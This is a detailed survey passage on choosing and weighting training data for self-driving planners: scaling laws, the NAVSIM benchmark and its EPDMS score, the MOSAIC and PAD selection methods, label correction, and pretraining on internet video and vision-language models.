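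Imitating a fleet's own driving carries a further risk. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose part of the range of their original data or degenerate in other ways. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' earlier work, reports a proof that such retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Neither result concerns driving logs, but both give a developer a reason to keep collecting human driving after the fleet can manage without it. A developer could also use human driving as a baseline, comparing how often oncoming traffic brakes for the fleet's cars and for human drivers at the same junctions, to detect the drift from 20% to 40% that the model's accuracy does not show.

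## Experiments on selecting road data

In 2018, researchers at Waymo described ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a car's path by imitating human drivers. A large set of ordinary driving recordings was not enough to train it because they contained too few recoveries from mistakes, so Waymo created artificial ones. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes ChauffeurNet as a system that synthesises disturbed versions of recorded scenes. In the left-turn example, a developer could take a good recording, move the car half a metre too far into the junction, and teach the network to rejoin the human driver's path from there.

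In Scheel and colleagues' experiment, similar disturbances greatly reduced a planner's failures without any extra driving data. Recording more hours of driving might also have reduced failures. To compare the two approaches, a developer needs to know how much performance improves with more data.

### How performance grows with data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computing power spent on it. For data, the usual form is a power law:

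error ≈ c · N^(−α)

In the formula error = cN^(−α), N is the number of training scenes, and researchers fit the constants c and α to their results. Every doubling of N multiplies the error by the same factor. If α is 0.32, each doubling cuts the error by about a fifth. A model that fails in 10% of test scenes after training on 1,000 scenes would then fail in 8% after 2,000 and in 6.4% after 4,000. Each doubling requires twice as many new scenes as the one before and lowers the failure rate by fewer percentage points.

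*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier scaling studies. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. Naumann and colleagues (2025) studied end-to-end models with larger networks and more cameras. Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) worked out the best model size for a given amount of computing, and found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. This finding can be compatible with comma.ai's experiment, in which the policy that best matched the recordings drove worst, because comma.ai compared different training methods, while a scaling study mostly compares larger and smaller versions of the same method.

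Jeon and colleagues ran a closed-loop test using Waymo's public motion dataset, which has over 400,000 scenes of nine seconds each. They removed scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator could not handle, leaving about 90,000. They trained imitation models on larger and larger subsets and measured collisions, departures from the road and progress towards a goal in unseen scenes. The results followed a power law but began to level off after roughly 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving, and the remaining scenes added little.

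The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning in the simulated scenes. These models made more progress than the models trained by imitation after only 1,000 scenes, and had far fewer collisions. The imitation models were therefore not limited by a lack of driving hours. However, the plateau was observed in one type of network in traffic without signals, and a larger network might plateau much later.

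Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the imitators had learned from the extra scenes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts, from a network's internal numbers alone, where a nearby vehicle will be one to four seconds later. If the predictions are accurate, the network holds that information in an accessible form. More training scenes helped the imitators to ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the imitators still picked up the critical vehicle too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, although emptier roads should be easier. This suggests that the imitators relied partly on vehicles irrelevant to the task.

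In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a network's wrong internal prediction about another vehicle with the correct one. The network's plan then often became safer, so the networks could plan around a hazard if they predicted it in time. Most recordings show cars going straight with little interaction, so a network has few examples from which to learn which vehicle matters.

### Scoring a planner on NAVSIM

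Researchers often compare selection methods on NAVSIM, a public benchmark that uses recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In the experiments below, the planner receives camera images and the car's own motion, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Software then calculates how the car would have fared on that path. NAVSIM's training set, Navtrain, was hand-picked from a larger collection called OpenScene. NavTest is the ordinary test set, and NavHard contains especially difficult scenes.

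The score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the formula:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The four terms at the front are penalties for collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and running traffic lights (TLC). The terms in brackets measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and comfort (HC and EC).

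A path that makes 80% of the possible progress, fails the extended comfort measure (EC) and is otherwise perfect scores (4 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0)/16, or 0.81. If the same path runs over the kerb, DAC becomes zero and so does the whole score. Published figures are averages over many scenes, multiplied by 100. A planner can raise its average by crashing less, making more progress or driving more smoothly, and the average alone doesn't show which of these improved.

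### Adding clips where the predicted gain is largest

Dimlioglu and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, use scaling curves to decide which recordings to add. Their method, MOSAIC, has four steps:

1. Divide the candidate clips into groups that are likely to teach different things. In the main experiments, the groups are the four cities.
2. Rank the clips within each group by how well the current planner scores on them. In the researchers' account of their ablations (tests that leave out one part of the method), the clips with the lowest scores come first.
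3. For each group, run small pilot trainings with some of its clips added, and fit a curve to the change in EPDMS.
4. Add one clip from the group whose curve predicts the largest gain from the next clip, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The curve for group i is

gain_i(n) = a_i · (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

where n is the number of clips added, a_i is the most the group can ever contribute, and τ_i determines how slowly the gain levels off. The next clip is worth about (a_i/τ_i) · e^(−n/τ_i).

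As an invented example, suppose group A can add at most 4 points with τ = 250, and group B at most 8 points with τ = 2,000. The first clip from A adds 0.016 points and the first from B adds 0.004, so MOSAIC starts with A. After about 350 clips, the next clip from A adds no more than the first from B would, and MOSAIC then takes most of its clips from B.

MOSAIC followed a similar pattern with the real cities. It first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, which gave the fastest early gains. After about 500 clips it turned mainly to Pittsburgh, where the gains were slower but lasted longer, until it had used up Pittsburgh's clips at around 3,700. Las Vegas clips gave the smallest gains, and MOSAIC left them until late.

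The planner began with 1,000 clips from OpenScene and an EPDMS of 72.0 on NavTest. Dimlioglu and colleagues then added 4,000 clips with each of five methods:

| How the clips were chosen | EPDMS | Share of clips needed to match random choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.4 | 100% |
| Where the planner was least certain | 73.5 | 200% |
| For variety (Coreset) | 83.6 | 25% |
| By weighting the cities (Chameleon) | 82.9 | 39% |
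| MOSAIC | 84.3 | 18% |

MOSAIC needed about 720 clips to match the results of 4,000 randomly chosen ones, a saving of about 80%. Coreset, an older method that selects only for variety, needed about 1,000, so most of the saving was possible without scaling curves. Coreset also had a slightly better collision score (97.1 against 97.0), although the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. MOSAIC's largest gain was in keeping the car on the drivable area, where the original planner was weak.

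On Navtrain, where people had already removed the dull scenes, the saving over random choice shrank to between 60% and 70%. When MOSAIC grouped Navtrain clips by automatically written captions instead of by city, a planner trained with 2,400 added clips matched one trained on all 4,141 in the pool.

The method assumes that each group contributes independently, so that clips from Boston don't make clips from Pittsburgh less useful. It also estimates each curve from two pilot runs, which are enough to determine the two unknowns, a and τ, but not to test whether the curve has the right shape.

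These experiments used very little data. The 4,000 added ten-second clips total about 11 hours, while the Tesla training set that NVIDIA described in 2021 held roughly 2,800 hours. A company with thousands of hours may already be on the flat part of every curve. If so, it would gain little from a better mix of ordinary driving and would need to find kinds of scenes it doesn't yet have.

### Valuing each clip for a given planner

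*PAD* (Policy-Aware Data Valuation; Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the value of each clip for one particular planner, whereas MOSAIC estimates the value of groups. Several of PAD's developers already held the thesis it tests, since they also wrote Xu and colleagues' survey of training methods, which argues that developers should care more about the value of their data than its volume.

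A direct way to value a clip would be to train the planner with and without it and compare the scores. With 208,413 candidates, that would take 208,413 extra trainings. PAD instead uses influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

1. Train the planner on real driving only.
2. Let it plan in 4,000 real scenes that it has not trained on, and calculate its EPDMS in each. Convert the scores to A_j, the number of standard deviations by which scene j lies above or below the average.
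3. For each candidate clip i, calculate the gradient q_i, which shows how the planner's error on that clip would respond to a small change in each of its parameters. Do the same for each of the 4,000 scenes, which gives q_j.
4. Estimate how much giving clip i slightly more weight would reduce the planner's error in scene j: g_ij = q_j · H⁻¹ · q_i. H describes how sharply the error on the real data rises as the parameters move.
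5. Add up the effects, weighted by the planner's scores: ψ_i = Σ_j A_j · g_ij.
6. Keep the clips with the highest ψ, and train the planner again on the real data plus these clips.

The curvature matrix H is too large to calculate, so PAD reduces each gradient to 2,048 random combinations of its entries and uses a simpler estimate of H.

Xu and colleagues explain that the weighting in step 5 favours training effects associated with strong driving and opposes those associated with weak driving. Suppose there are just two test scenes, and the planner scores one standard deviation above average in the first and one below in the second. A clip that would reduce its error by 3 units in the first scene and 1 in the second gets a value of 3 − 1 = 2. A clip that would reduce its error by 1 unit in the first and 3 in the second gets −2, even though it would help most where the planner is weakest. Xu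 and colleagues also state that ψ is a proxy for the effect on EPDMS. Someone looking for clips to fix a planner's dangerous habits would probably have designed the weighting the other way round, so the case for PAD rests on its results.

The candidates were synthetic. Automated "pseudo-experts" had driven in simulated variations of real scenes, some of them demonstrating recoveries. Here are the results for DiffusionDrive, a planner that refines a set of rough candidate paths, with a few components of the NavTest score:

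| Training data | NavTest EPDMS | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Extended comfort | NavHard EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84.8 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 27.9 |
| Real and whole synthetic pool | 85.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 31.3 |
| Real and a random quarter | 85.7 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 79.0 | 29.2 |
| Real and PAD's quarter | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 32.9 |
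| Human driver | 90.3 | 100 | 100 | 87.4 | 90.1 | – |

On NavTest, a random quarter of the pool did as well as the whole pool, and PAD's quarter did clearly better than either. PAD's quarter gained 3.5 points over real data alone, but the collision score rose by only 0.1, so the gain is little evidence about crashes. By the EPDMS formula, about three-quarters of the gain came from progress, on which the planner now scored well above the human driver.

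Even the gain in progress needs some caution, because the progress scores of the three planners that Xu and colleagues tested cluster around 87 or around 96 with no clear relation to the training data. LTF, a simpler planner, scored 95.1 on real data alone. Some of the results may come from a slightly different version of the scoring, which could explain the clusters. The comparison between PAD's quarter and the random quarter avoids this problem because both have the high progress score. PAD is still 2.6 points ahead, mainly because its paths are smoother and stay on the drivable area more often. The researchers trained with one random seed, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

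NavHard has two stages, and the second, which uses synthetic views from new positions, is much harder for planners. DiffusionDrive trained on real data alone scored 95.1 for lane keeping in the first stage but only 45.9 in the second. ChauffeurNet's disturbed scenes were meant to address the same trouble with unfamiliar positions. PAD's clips raised the second-stage score to 59.4, but extended comfort in that stage fell from 71.8 to 46.7. Unlike on NavTest, the whole pool beat a random quarter of it, so more data did help in difficult scenes. PAD's total of 32.9 was below the 33.5 published for a rival method, AutoScale, though Xu and colleagues could not rerun AutoScale because its code isn't public.

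### Can one clip help one planner and harm another?

Xu and colleagues calculated values for the same synthetic clips with three planners: DiffusionDrive, LTF and MeanFuser, which generates several paths and combines them. The resulting rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. About 26% of the clips in one planner's top quarter were also in another's, close to the 25% expected by chance.

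The researchers conclude that a clip's value depends entirely on the planner being trained. A clip of a left turn through a tight gap might help one planner learn to judge gaps but cause another that already pulls out too early to pull out even earlier. If they are right, a dataset that made one company's car safer would not necessarily do the same for another's.

But rankings would also disagree if the estimates were mostly noise, and one experiment provides evidence against that. The researchers sorted the pool by value for DiffusionDrive, divided it into five equal groups, and retrained with one group missing each time. The score rose by 0.7 points without the lowest group and by 1.4 without the next lowest, and it fell by 1.3 without the highest. The effects of removing the other two groups were too small to distinguish from zero. So the values do carry information about large groups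 of clips, at least for DiffusionDrive. The loss from removing the top group came almost entirely from a 15-point drop in extended comfort, so the highest-valued clips mainly helped the model drive smoothly.

Nobody has yet shown the effect for single clips by retraining. A more direct test would be to train LTF on the quarter of the data chosen for DiffusionDrive, and DiffusionDrive on the quarter chosen for LTF. If each planner did much better when trained on the quarter chosen for it, noise could not explain the disagreement.

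More important for safety, adding the whole synthetic pool made DiffusionDrive worse in 32% of NavTest scenes, LTF in 45% and MeanFuser in 51%, even though it raised the average score of all three planners. Adding only the quarter selected by PAD made them worse in 12% to 13% of scenes. A developer who checked only the average score could have approved an update that made the car drive worse in up to about half of the scenes tested.

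### Favouring rare events

A developer who already has a large dataset can keep all of it and show the training procedure some parts more often. Guillen-Perez, an independent researcher, tested this with over 100,000 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. He used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards but only in existing recordings, without letting the model act. The models differed in how often they saw each moment or scene, and he compared three reasons for showing something more often:

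- Hand-written rules detected danger, such as hard braking or another vehicle on a collision course.
- Five simpler models, each trained on a different 80% of the data, disagreed about what to do.
- The human driver did something statistically rare, such as swerving.

In closed-loop simulation, the model that saw every moment equally often collided in 16% of scenes. Favouring moments that met the danger rules lowered this to 8%, favouring rare actions to 6.5%, and favouring disagreement to 5.5%. Favouring disagreement also cut red-light violations from 15% to 2.5%. Weighting whole scenes instead of single moments helped less, with collisions in 8.5% to 11.5% of scenes.

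Guillen-Perez reports that he tested on 1,000 scenes, yet all the collision, off-road, success and red-light rates in his results are multiples of half a percent. Rates from 200 scenes would always be such multiples, but rates from 1,000 scenes probably wouldn't be unless he rounded them. Even with 200 scenes, a drop from 32 collisions to 11 is substantial, but the difference between 13 and 11 is too small to show which of the two best methods is better. Some of the improvement may also come from training the models to imitate the human driver first. A model that began this way but was trained on all the data equally often collided in 14% of scenes, and the description of the training suggests that the weighted models also began with imitation.

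Selecting data by model uncertainty worked best in Guillen-Perez's experiment but worst in the MOSAIC comparison, where uncertain clips improved the planner less than random ones did. Two differences between the setups could explain this. Guillen-Perez measured disagreement between five models, whereas Dimlioglu and colleagues measured how widely one model spread its probability across possible paths, which may be high just because several paths are equally good. Guillen-Perez's models also continued to train on ordinary driving, while a small set of clips chosen only for uncertainty leaves little room for it. For a developer using the survey's formula for the value of a scene, the uncertainty term U therefore needs testing before it gets much weight.

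Chang, Shen and colleagues, in *Test-Time Coverage*, also found a benefit from rare events, but with a different method. Their method, TTCov, selects training clips that resemble scenes from the place where the car will drive. A language model breaks descriptions of the test scenes into short statements, such as "pedestrian crosses crosswalk", and software counts how often each statement occurs. TTCov then adds training clips one at a time, choosing whichever clip brings the statement frequencies in the training set closest to those in the test scenes.

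The researchers trained LTF on clips from OpenScene and tested it on NavHard. With the same amount of data, random selection scored 20.2, TTCov's automatic selection 24.4 and the hand-picked Navtrain set 24.7. Giving extra weight to clips with rare content raised the score to 26.2, although the training set then matched the test scenes less closely. Matching the expected traffic exactly was apparently not the best preparation for difficult scenes.

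TTCov uses the test scenes, but not their correct answers, to choose its training data. The other methods in the comparison choose theirs without access to the test scenes. TTCov's approach is reasonable for a robotaxi company preparing for one city, because the company can record the streets before it starts service there. The score is less informative about places and events that nobody anticipated. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that TTCov cannot search for very rare cases that are missing from both the test scenes and the language model's knowledge.

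### Correcting what the clip teaches

A network can still learn the wrong thing from a well-chosen clip if the label is misleading. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light that turns green one second later. The label for the current image is the path the human driver took over the next two seconds, so it includes pulling away even though the image shows a red light. From many such examples, a network may learn to creep forward at red lights, or to look for signs of a coming green that aren't there.

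In *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Chang, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, call this future leakage and treat it as a source of causal confusion. They wrote software that finds the moments when a light turns green or a stationary car changes from braking to accelerating. For a fixed interval before each moment, the software replaces the label with an instruction to stay still and brake fully, but leaves the images unchanged.

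The experiment compared a model trained on the original labels with one trained on the corrected labels. Both were trained on 2.6 million frames from a simulator and drove each of ten simulated routes three times. The average driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, rose from 73.0 with the original labels to 87.2 out of 100 with the corrected ones. The score improved on every route, including a roundabout (from 73 to 98), where traffic lights are unlikely to explain the gain. The software also corrects labels for stopping behind other cars and moving off again, which may explain it. The experiment included only three runs per route, and the simulator reports the exact state of every traffic light, which recordings from a real car do not.

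The recorded driving was the same for both models, so neither volume nor selection explains the difference. The result also shows a gap in methods like PAD, which calculate a clip's value using its existing label. They might reject a clip whose only fault is a label that software could repair.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Dimlioglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which EPDMS correlated strongly with closed-loop driving, which is a good reason to prefer it to distance from the human path. But the planners that PAD tested plan only four seconds ahead. A car making an unprotected left turn may have to wait, creep forward, start and then abandon the turn, which takes much longer than four seconds. The errors that build up over a hundred steps in Ross and Bagnell's analysis have little time to accumulate in the eight steps of a four-second path.

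The traffic is also mostly recorded, and NAVSIM's developers call it a non-reactive simulation. A planner that turns left in front of an oncoming van is therefore scored as colliding even if a real driver would have slowed down in time. A planner also gets no credit for signalling its intentions clearly, for instance by edging forward, because the van cannot respond. NavHard's extra views test whether a planner can cope with an unusual position, but they do not show how other drivers would react to it. Jeon and colleagues also point to research in which planners did well on standard benchmarks while using only the car's own motion and ignoring other road users.

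None of these experiments measured crashes on a road. PAD's benchmark uses selected scenes, traffic that does not respond to the planner's car, and a planner without the separate safety checks that a product would have. Nobody can therefore convert its scores into crash rates on the road, or PAD's extra 3.5 points into crashes avoided per million miles. For example, reading PAD's collision score of 98.3 as a collision in 1.7% of four-second scenes would imply a crash about every four minutes, and no company would put such a car on the road.

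## Experiments on training with internet video, images and text

Selection methods can only choose among scenes that someone has recorded, and hardly any fleet has recorded an elephant in the road or a flooded street. People have posted videos of both online, along with thousands of hours of ordinary driving, much of it from cities where most self-driving companies have never sent a car. Since 2022, several research groups have tested whether such material improves a driving model, most of them on the NAVSIM benchmark.

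All these systems learn from fixed datasets, not from live interaction with internet users. Other researchers have tested the risk that someone has planted harmful material in a dataset.

### What a dashcam video leaves out

Suppose someone has posted a dashcam video of the unprotected left turn. The car stops in the junction, an oncoming van passes, and the car turns. The video doesn't record the steering, pedals or speed.

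In *SelfD*, Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar (2022) trained a planner to predict a car's path from a single camera image. The planner was much more accurate when it was also given the car's speed. Its average error was more than 4 metres without the speed, and 1.14 metres with the speed and a route command such as "turn left".

The developer doesn't know the camera's calibration either, which includes its focal length and the way the driver mounted it. An object's height in the image is

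h = f · H / Z

where H is its real height, Z its distance and f the focal length in pixels. A van 2 metres high takes up 50 pixels if it is 60 metres away and f is 1,500, but also if it is 40 metres away and f is 1,000. If the true focal length is 1,500 and the developer assumes 1,000, the van will seem 20 metres too close. The same mistake shrinks the car's own path, so a turn that covered 15 metres may enter the training data as one of 10.

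Driving video from the internet doesn't show why the driver acted. A car that stops may have waited for a van in view, or for a pedestrian just outside the frame. If the car drives straight on, the developer can't tell whether the driver ever wanted to turn. A company's own car would have recorded the view to the sides, but *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Strong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most driving videos online have only one viewpoint.

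### Guessing the missing actions

Earlier planners marked a path on the image and converted it into map positions, which requires calibration. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues had SelfD's planner output map positions directly and learn the conversion from examples. This change alone reduced its error in one test from 1.86 metres to 1.14.

For the missing actions, SelfD uses guesses:

1. Train a planner on a small set of road recordings that include the driver's path, speed and route command.
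2. Give it single images from YouTube driving videos, each with several invented speeds and commands, and store the path it proposes for each combination.
3. Train a new planner on the YouTube images and these proposed paths.
4. Continue training the new planner on the original road recordings.

For an image of a junction, the planner might propose one path for turning left at 3 metres per second and another for going straight on at 10. The researchers call this "what if" augmentation. They trained the original planner on recordings from Boston, used ten hours of YouTube video in the main comparison, and tested on recordings from other places. The table gives the average distance from the human driver's path in metres:

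| Training | Singapore | Argoverse dataset | Waymo dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston recordings only | 1.14 | 1.07 | 2.17 |
| YouTube with guessed paths only | 1.19 | 1.13 | 2.24 |
| YouTube with guessed paths, then Boston | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| YouTube with estimated real paths, then Boston | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.01 |

Training on YouTube videos alone gave slightly worse results than training on Boston data alone. The YouTube videos improved results, by up to 24%, only when the planner was then trained again on road recordings with known actions.

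For the last row, the researchers estimated each YouTube driver's actual path using visual odometry, which infers a camera's movement from changes in the image. These paths were so noisy that a planner trained on them alone was off by 4 to 5 metres. Even after the Boston training, it did worse than the planner with guessed paths.

The better method therefore learns nothing from how the YouTube drivers behave, so it can't pick up a reckless driver's habits or a skilled driver's technique. The videos contributed unfamiliar streets, cameras and lighting, and all the driving examples came from Boston.

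The YouTube videos helped by adding conditions missing from the Boston recordings, such as night driving. SelfD reduced the error on Singapore's night scenes by 23%, from 1.67 metres to 1.28, compared with 12% for Singapore as a whole. The improvement in rain on Waymo's dataset was small (0.70 to 0.67), but the Boston recordings already included rain. The night-time error on Argoverse rose, though Zhang and colleagues caution that this test contained very few scenes.

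These are open-loop results. The researchers also ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, using unlabelled simulated images in place of YouTube videos. Adding unlabelled images from the training town raised the share of routes the planner completed in a different town from 12% to 25%, but its collision rate stayed about the same (11.3 per 10 kilometres before, 11.5 after). Adding unlabelled images from that town as well lowered the collision rate to 5.2. A company can collect such images by sending its own cameras through a city before it starts service, so this result supports local recording as much as it supports using web data.

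### Using other models as teachers

Strong and colleagues' method, LFG, extracts more from each video by using the outputs of existing vision models, called teachers, as training labels. One teacher, π³, reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from ordinary images and estimates how the camera moved. Another marks each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. Two more detect people and vehicles and track them from frame to frame, so that software can work out which are moving.

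The teachers process the whole clip, but LFG receives only the first part and must predict the teachers' outputs for all of it. In the left-turn example, it must predict from a few frames where the van will be in the next few. LFG learns about motion this way without any record of the pedals or steering.

The videos come from OpenDV, a collection of more than 1,700 hours of YouTube driving videos from 244 cities in 40 countries. LFG used a subset of about two million samples. Strong and colleagues describe the method as label-free, and the YouTube videos are unlabelled, but the teacher model that marks pixels was trained on Cityscapes, a labelled set of street images.

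Teachers also make mistakes. In one scene, they marked a parked car as moving, while LFG correctly predicted that it was stationary. LFG also identified regions of the image more accurately than the teacher it had learned this from, despite having only half the frames. A student can evidently average out some of its teachers' random errors, but not errors that a teacher makes every time with the same kind of object.

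To turn LFG into a planner, the researchers froze the network and trained a small additional one on NAVSIM's road recordings, using only the front camera. They scored it by PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, which has fewer terms. The two scores are not comparable. A human driver gets 94.8 on PDMS. The columns show how much of NAVSIM's labelled training data each planner received:

| Starting network | 1% | 10% | All |
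|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained on general images | 60.0 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| π³ | 56.2 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| LFG | 66.3 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| LFG with twice as much YouTube video | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive, with three cameras and lidar | 64.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 |

LFG matched DINOv3's score with a tenth of the labelled data. LFG is built on π³, so the difference between their scores is roughly the contribution of the YouTube training and some added layers. That difference shrank from 10.1 points with 1% of the labels to 2.4 points with all of them. Doubling the amount of YouTube video added another 10 points with 1% of the labels, but nothing with all of them.

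In this experiment, web video mostly replaced labelled road data. That is valuable to a company with a few dozen hours of recordings. NAVSIM's full training set, about 103,000 scenes, is small beside what Tesla or Waymo collects, so a company with a large fleet might gain very little from web video in ordinary traffic. DiffusionDrive, which did not have this pretraining, also scored nearly 3 points higher than the pretrained model once it had all the labels, although its extra sensors may explain the difference.

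Strong and colleagues report a better collision score for LFG than for DiffusionDrive, 98.2 against 96.8. But *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists DiffusionDrive's score as 98.2 on the same benchmark, so LFG's lead is doubtful.

### Video that has nothing to do with driving

Wang and colleagues tested whether general video also helps. They used V-JEPA 2, a general-purpose video model trained to predict hidden parts of a video. It predicts a numerical summary of those parts rather than their pixels, so it doesn't have to reproduce details such as every leaf on a tree.

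A simple planner trained on NAVSIM scored higher when its vision network had learned from general video than when it had learned from still images. The planner scored 76.1 with DINOv2, which learned from still images, 83.4 with a network that learned from images and their captions, and 86.1 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from general video. Training V-JEPA 2 further on 330 hours of driving video from public datasets raised the score to 89.0.

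In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also started with V-JEPA 2, but driving video helped much less, raising the score from 88.9 to 89.2, probably because their planner was better to begin with. When Wang and colleagues used their own stronger planner, driving video also raised its EPDMS by only 0.3, from 85.8 to 86.1. As with LFG, pretraining contributed less when the rest of the system was better.

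The choice of planner also affects how networks compare. DINOv2 scored 84.4 in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, over 8 points more than in Wang and colleagues', although Zhu and colleagues' version also had extra training on driving video. A single benchmark table is weak evidence that one kind of web material is better than another.

Zhu and colleagues' results also indicate how much still depends on recorded driving. When they froze a vision network already trained on general video and driving video, and trained only the planner on human paths, the score was 85.7. When they also trained the vision network on those paths, the score rose to 89.2. After the video training, the network evidently still missed much of what the planner needed from the images.

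On NavHard, the benchmark's set of difficult scenes, their finished system scored 34.4, compared with 27.5 for DiffusionDrive. But its lane-keeping score from the unfamiliar positions in the second stage was 47.8, barely above DiffusionDrive's 46.4. Videos of normal driving contain few recoveries, whatever their source. The synthetic recoveries that PAD selected had raised DiffusionDrive's lane-keeping score from these positions to 59.4.

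### Turning a video generator into a driver

A network that can generate a convincing video of traffic must have learned something about how traffic moves. *DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to use this knowledge for driving by adapting Wan2.2, an openly available video generator. The adapted model generates a video of the next four seconds of the drive, then outputs the car movements that fit it. It learns the second step from road recordings, where the car's true movements are known.

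In the left-turn example, the generated video might show the junction swinging round as the car turns behind the van. The network then outputs the path that would produce this view. If the video wrongly shows the van slowing down, the network may output a path in front of it, which would be the right path if the van were actually slowing down.

Because a video generator has no particular destination in mind, a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, supplies a short text for each step, with advice such as to yield or proceed. Shi and colleagues trained the system on clips of 20 seconds from a dataset that NVIDIA released, in which cars had recorded their own motion. The table shows the average distance from the human path over four seconds, in metres:

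| Training clips | Approximate hours | Same text for every scene | New text for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 20,000 | 111 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 556 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Training on 25 times as many clips reduced the error by 18%, or about 4% per doubling, when each step had new text. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model had not yet reached its limit. The result shows that a model already trained on a great deal of general video can still improve with hundreds of hours of recorded driving. It doesn't measure the effect of adding more web video, because the added clips are road data.

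Another experiment tested how much the generator's original training helped. The full system had an error of 0.83 metres. A network that started from random values instead of the pretrained generator had an error of 1.10 metres. A network that started from the pretrained generator but trained only on the car's movements, without continuing to predict video, had the largest error, 1.23 metres.

When the developers dropped the video task, starting from a pretrained generator therefore gave worse results than starting without pretraining. Shi and colleagues say this happened because training on movements alone does not preserve what the generator had learned about how scenes develop. A model may similarly lose what it learned about rare sights, such as elephants, during months of training on commuter traffic.

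The size of the benefit from pretraining is less certain. The network without pretraining apparently kept the video task, so the comparison with 1.23 changes both the pretraining and the video task. All the runs also used the same optimisation settings, including a very low learning rate. That rate is normal for adjusting a pretrained network but slow for training one from scratch, so it may have put the network without pretraining at a disadvantage. The runs were also scored by distance from the human path, and in comma.ai's experiment the policy that scored best on this measure drove worst.

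DriveWAM also scored 90.1 PDMS on NAVSIM with a single camera. The initial version of the generator came from a robotics project, so its earlier training may have included more than general video.

### Starting from web text and images

Text can state rules that a video only implies, for example that drivers must obey a police officer and ignore the lights.

EMMA, a research model that Waymo presented in 2024, is built on Google's Gemini. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, Vanhoucke explains that EMMA receives camera images, along with a route command and the car's recent motion written as text, and outputs the points through which the car should drive. The slides report competitive results on two public road datasets. These results do not show how much training on web data helped, which would require a comparison with the same model without Gemini's earlier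 training.

Notes on a talk by Jyh-Jing Hwang, one of EMMA's developers, illustrate what Waymo hoped to gain (AI Engineer, 2025). Given a driving video in which a flock of birds suddenly took off in front of the car, Gemini described the event and recommended slowing down and staying alert, which Hwang called a "perfect answer". This shows that a general model can give sensible advice about an event that is rare in driving data. However, a car with ordinary obstacle detection might also have slowed down, so the advice might not have changed what the car did.

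The technology news site techyes (2024) reported that EMMA also could not use lidar or radar and could process only a few images at a time. At a junction, it would therefore have to judge the van's position and speed from those few images, without measuring distance directly.

In its later design, Waymo further trains a Gemini-based vision-language model on its own driving data and tasks. It runs this model alongside an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. If the language model describes a clear road but the lidar detects an object 20 metres ahead, the system at least has evidence that the description is wrong.

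NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, so they also start from a network trained on images and text. Alpamayo-1.5 has ten billion parameters and, according to Shi and colleagues, learned from roughly 80,000 hours of driving, nearly 50 times the length of the OpenDV collection. This is far more driving than any human has done, and it is in addition to whatever the model learned from the web.

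Shi and colleagues compared Alpamayo-1.5 with DriveWAM and with VaVAM, a video model trained on about 1,700 hours of OpenDV. Over three seconds, the average error was 0.47 metres for DriveWAM, 0.80 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 2.31 for VaVAM. The test doesn't show that video generators outperform language models, because DriveWAM used a language model too. Shi and colleagues also chose the 1,000 test clips themselves, from the dataset on which they had trained DriveWAM, and limited every model to one camera and one proposed path. Alpamayo's training had included the same dataset, whereas VaVAM's result may partly reflect unfamiliar cars and cameras.

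Models first trained on images and text have no clear lead on NAVSIM. Shi and colleagues list AutoVLA at 89.1 PDMS, DriveVLA-W0 at 88.4 and ReCogDrive at 86.5. DiffusionDrive, which has no language model, scores 88.1. On the difficult scenes of NavHard, Zhu and colleagues list ReCogDrive at 25.7, below DiffusionDrive's 27.5. This is only weak evidence against the idea that web knowledge helps mainly with unusual events, because NavHard is difficult mainly for its awkward positions and manoeuvres and contains few of the strange objects for which web knowledge should be most useful.

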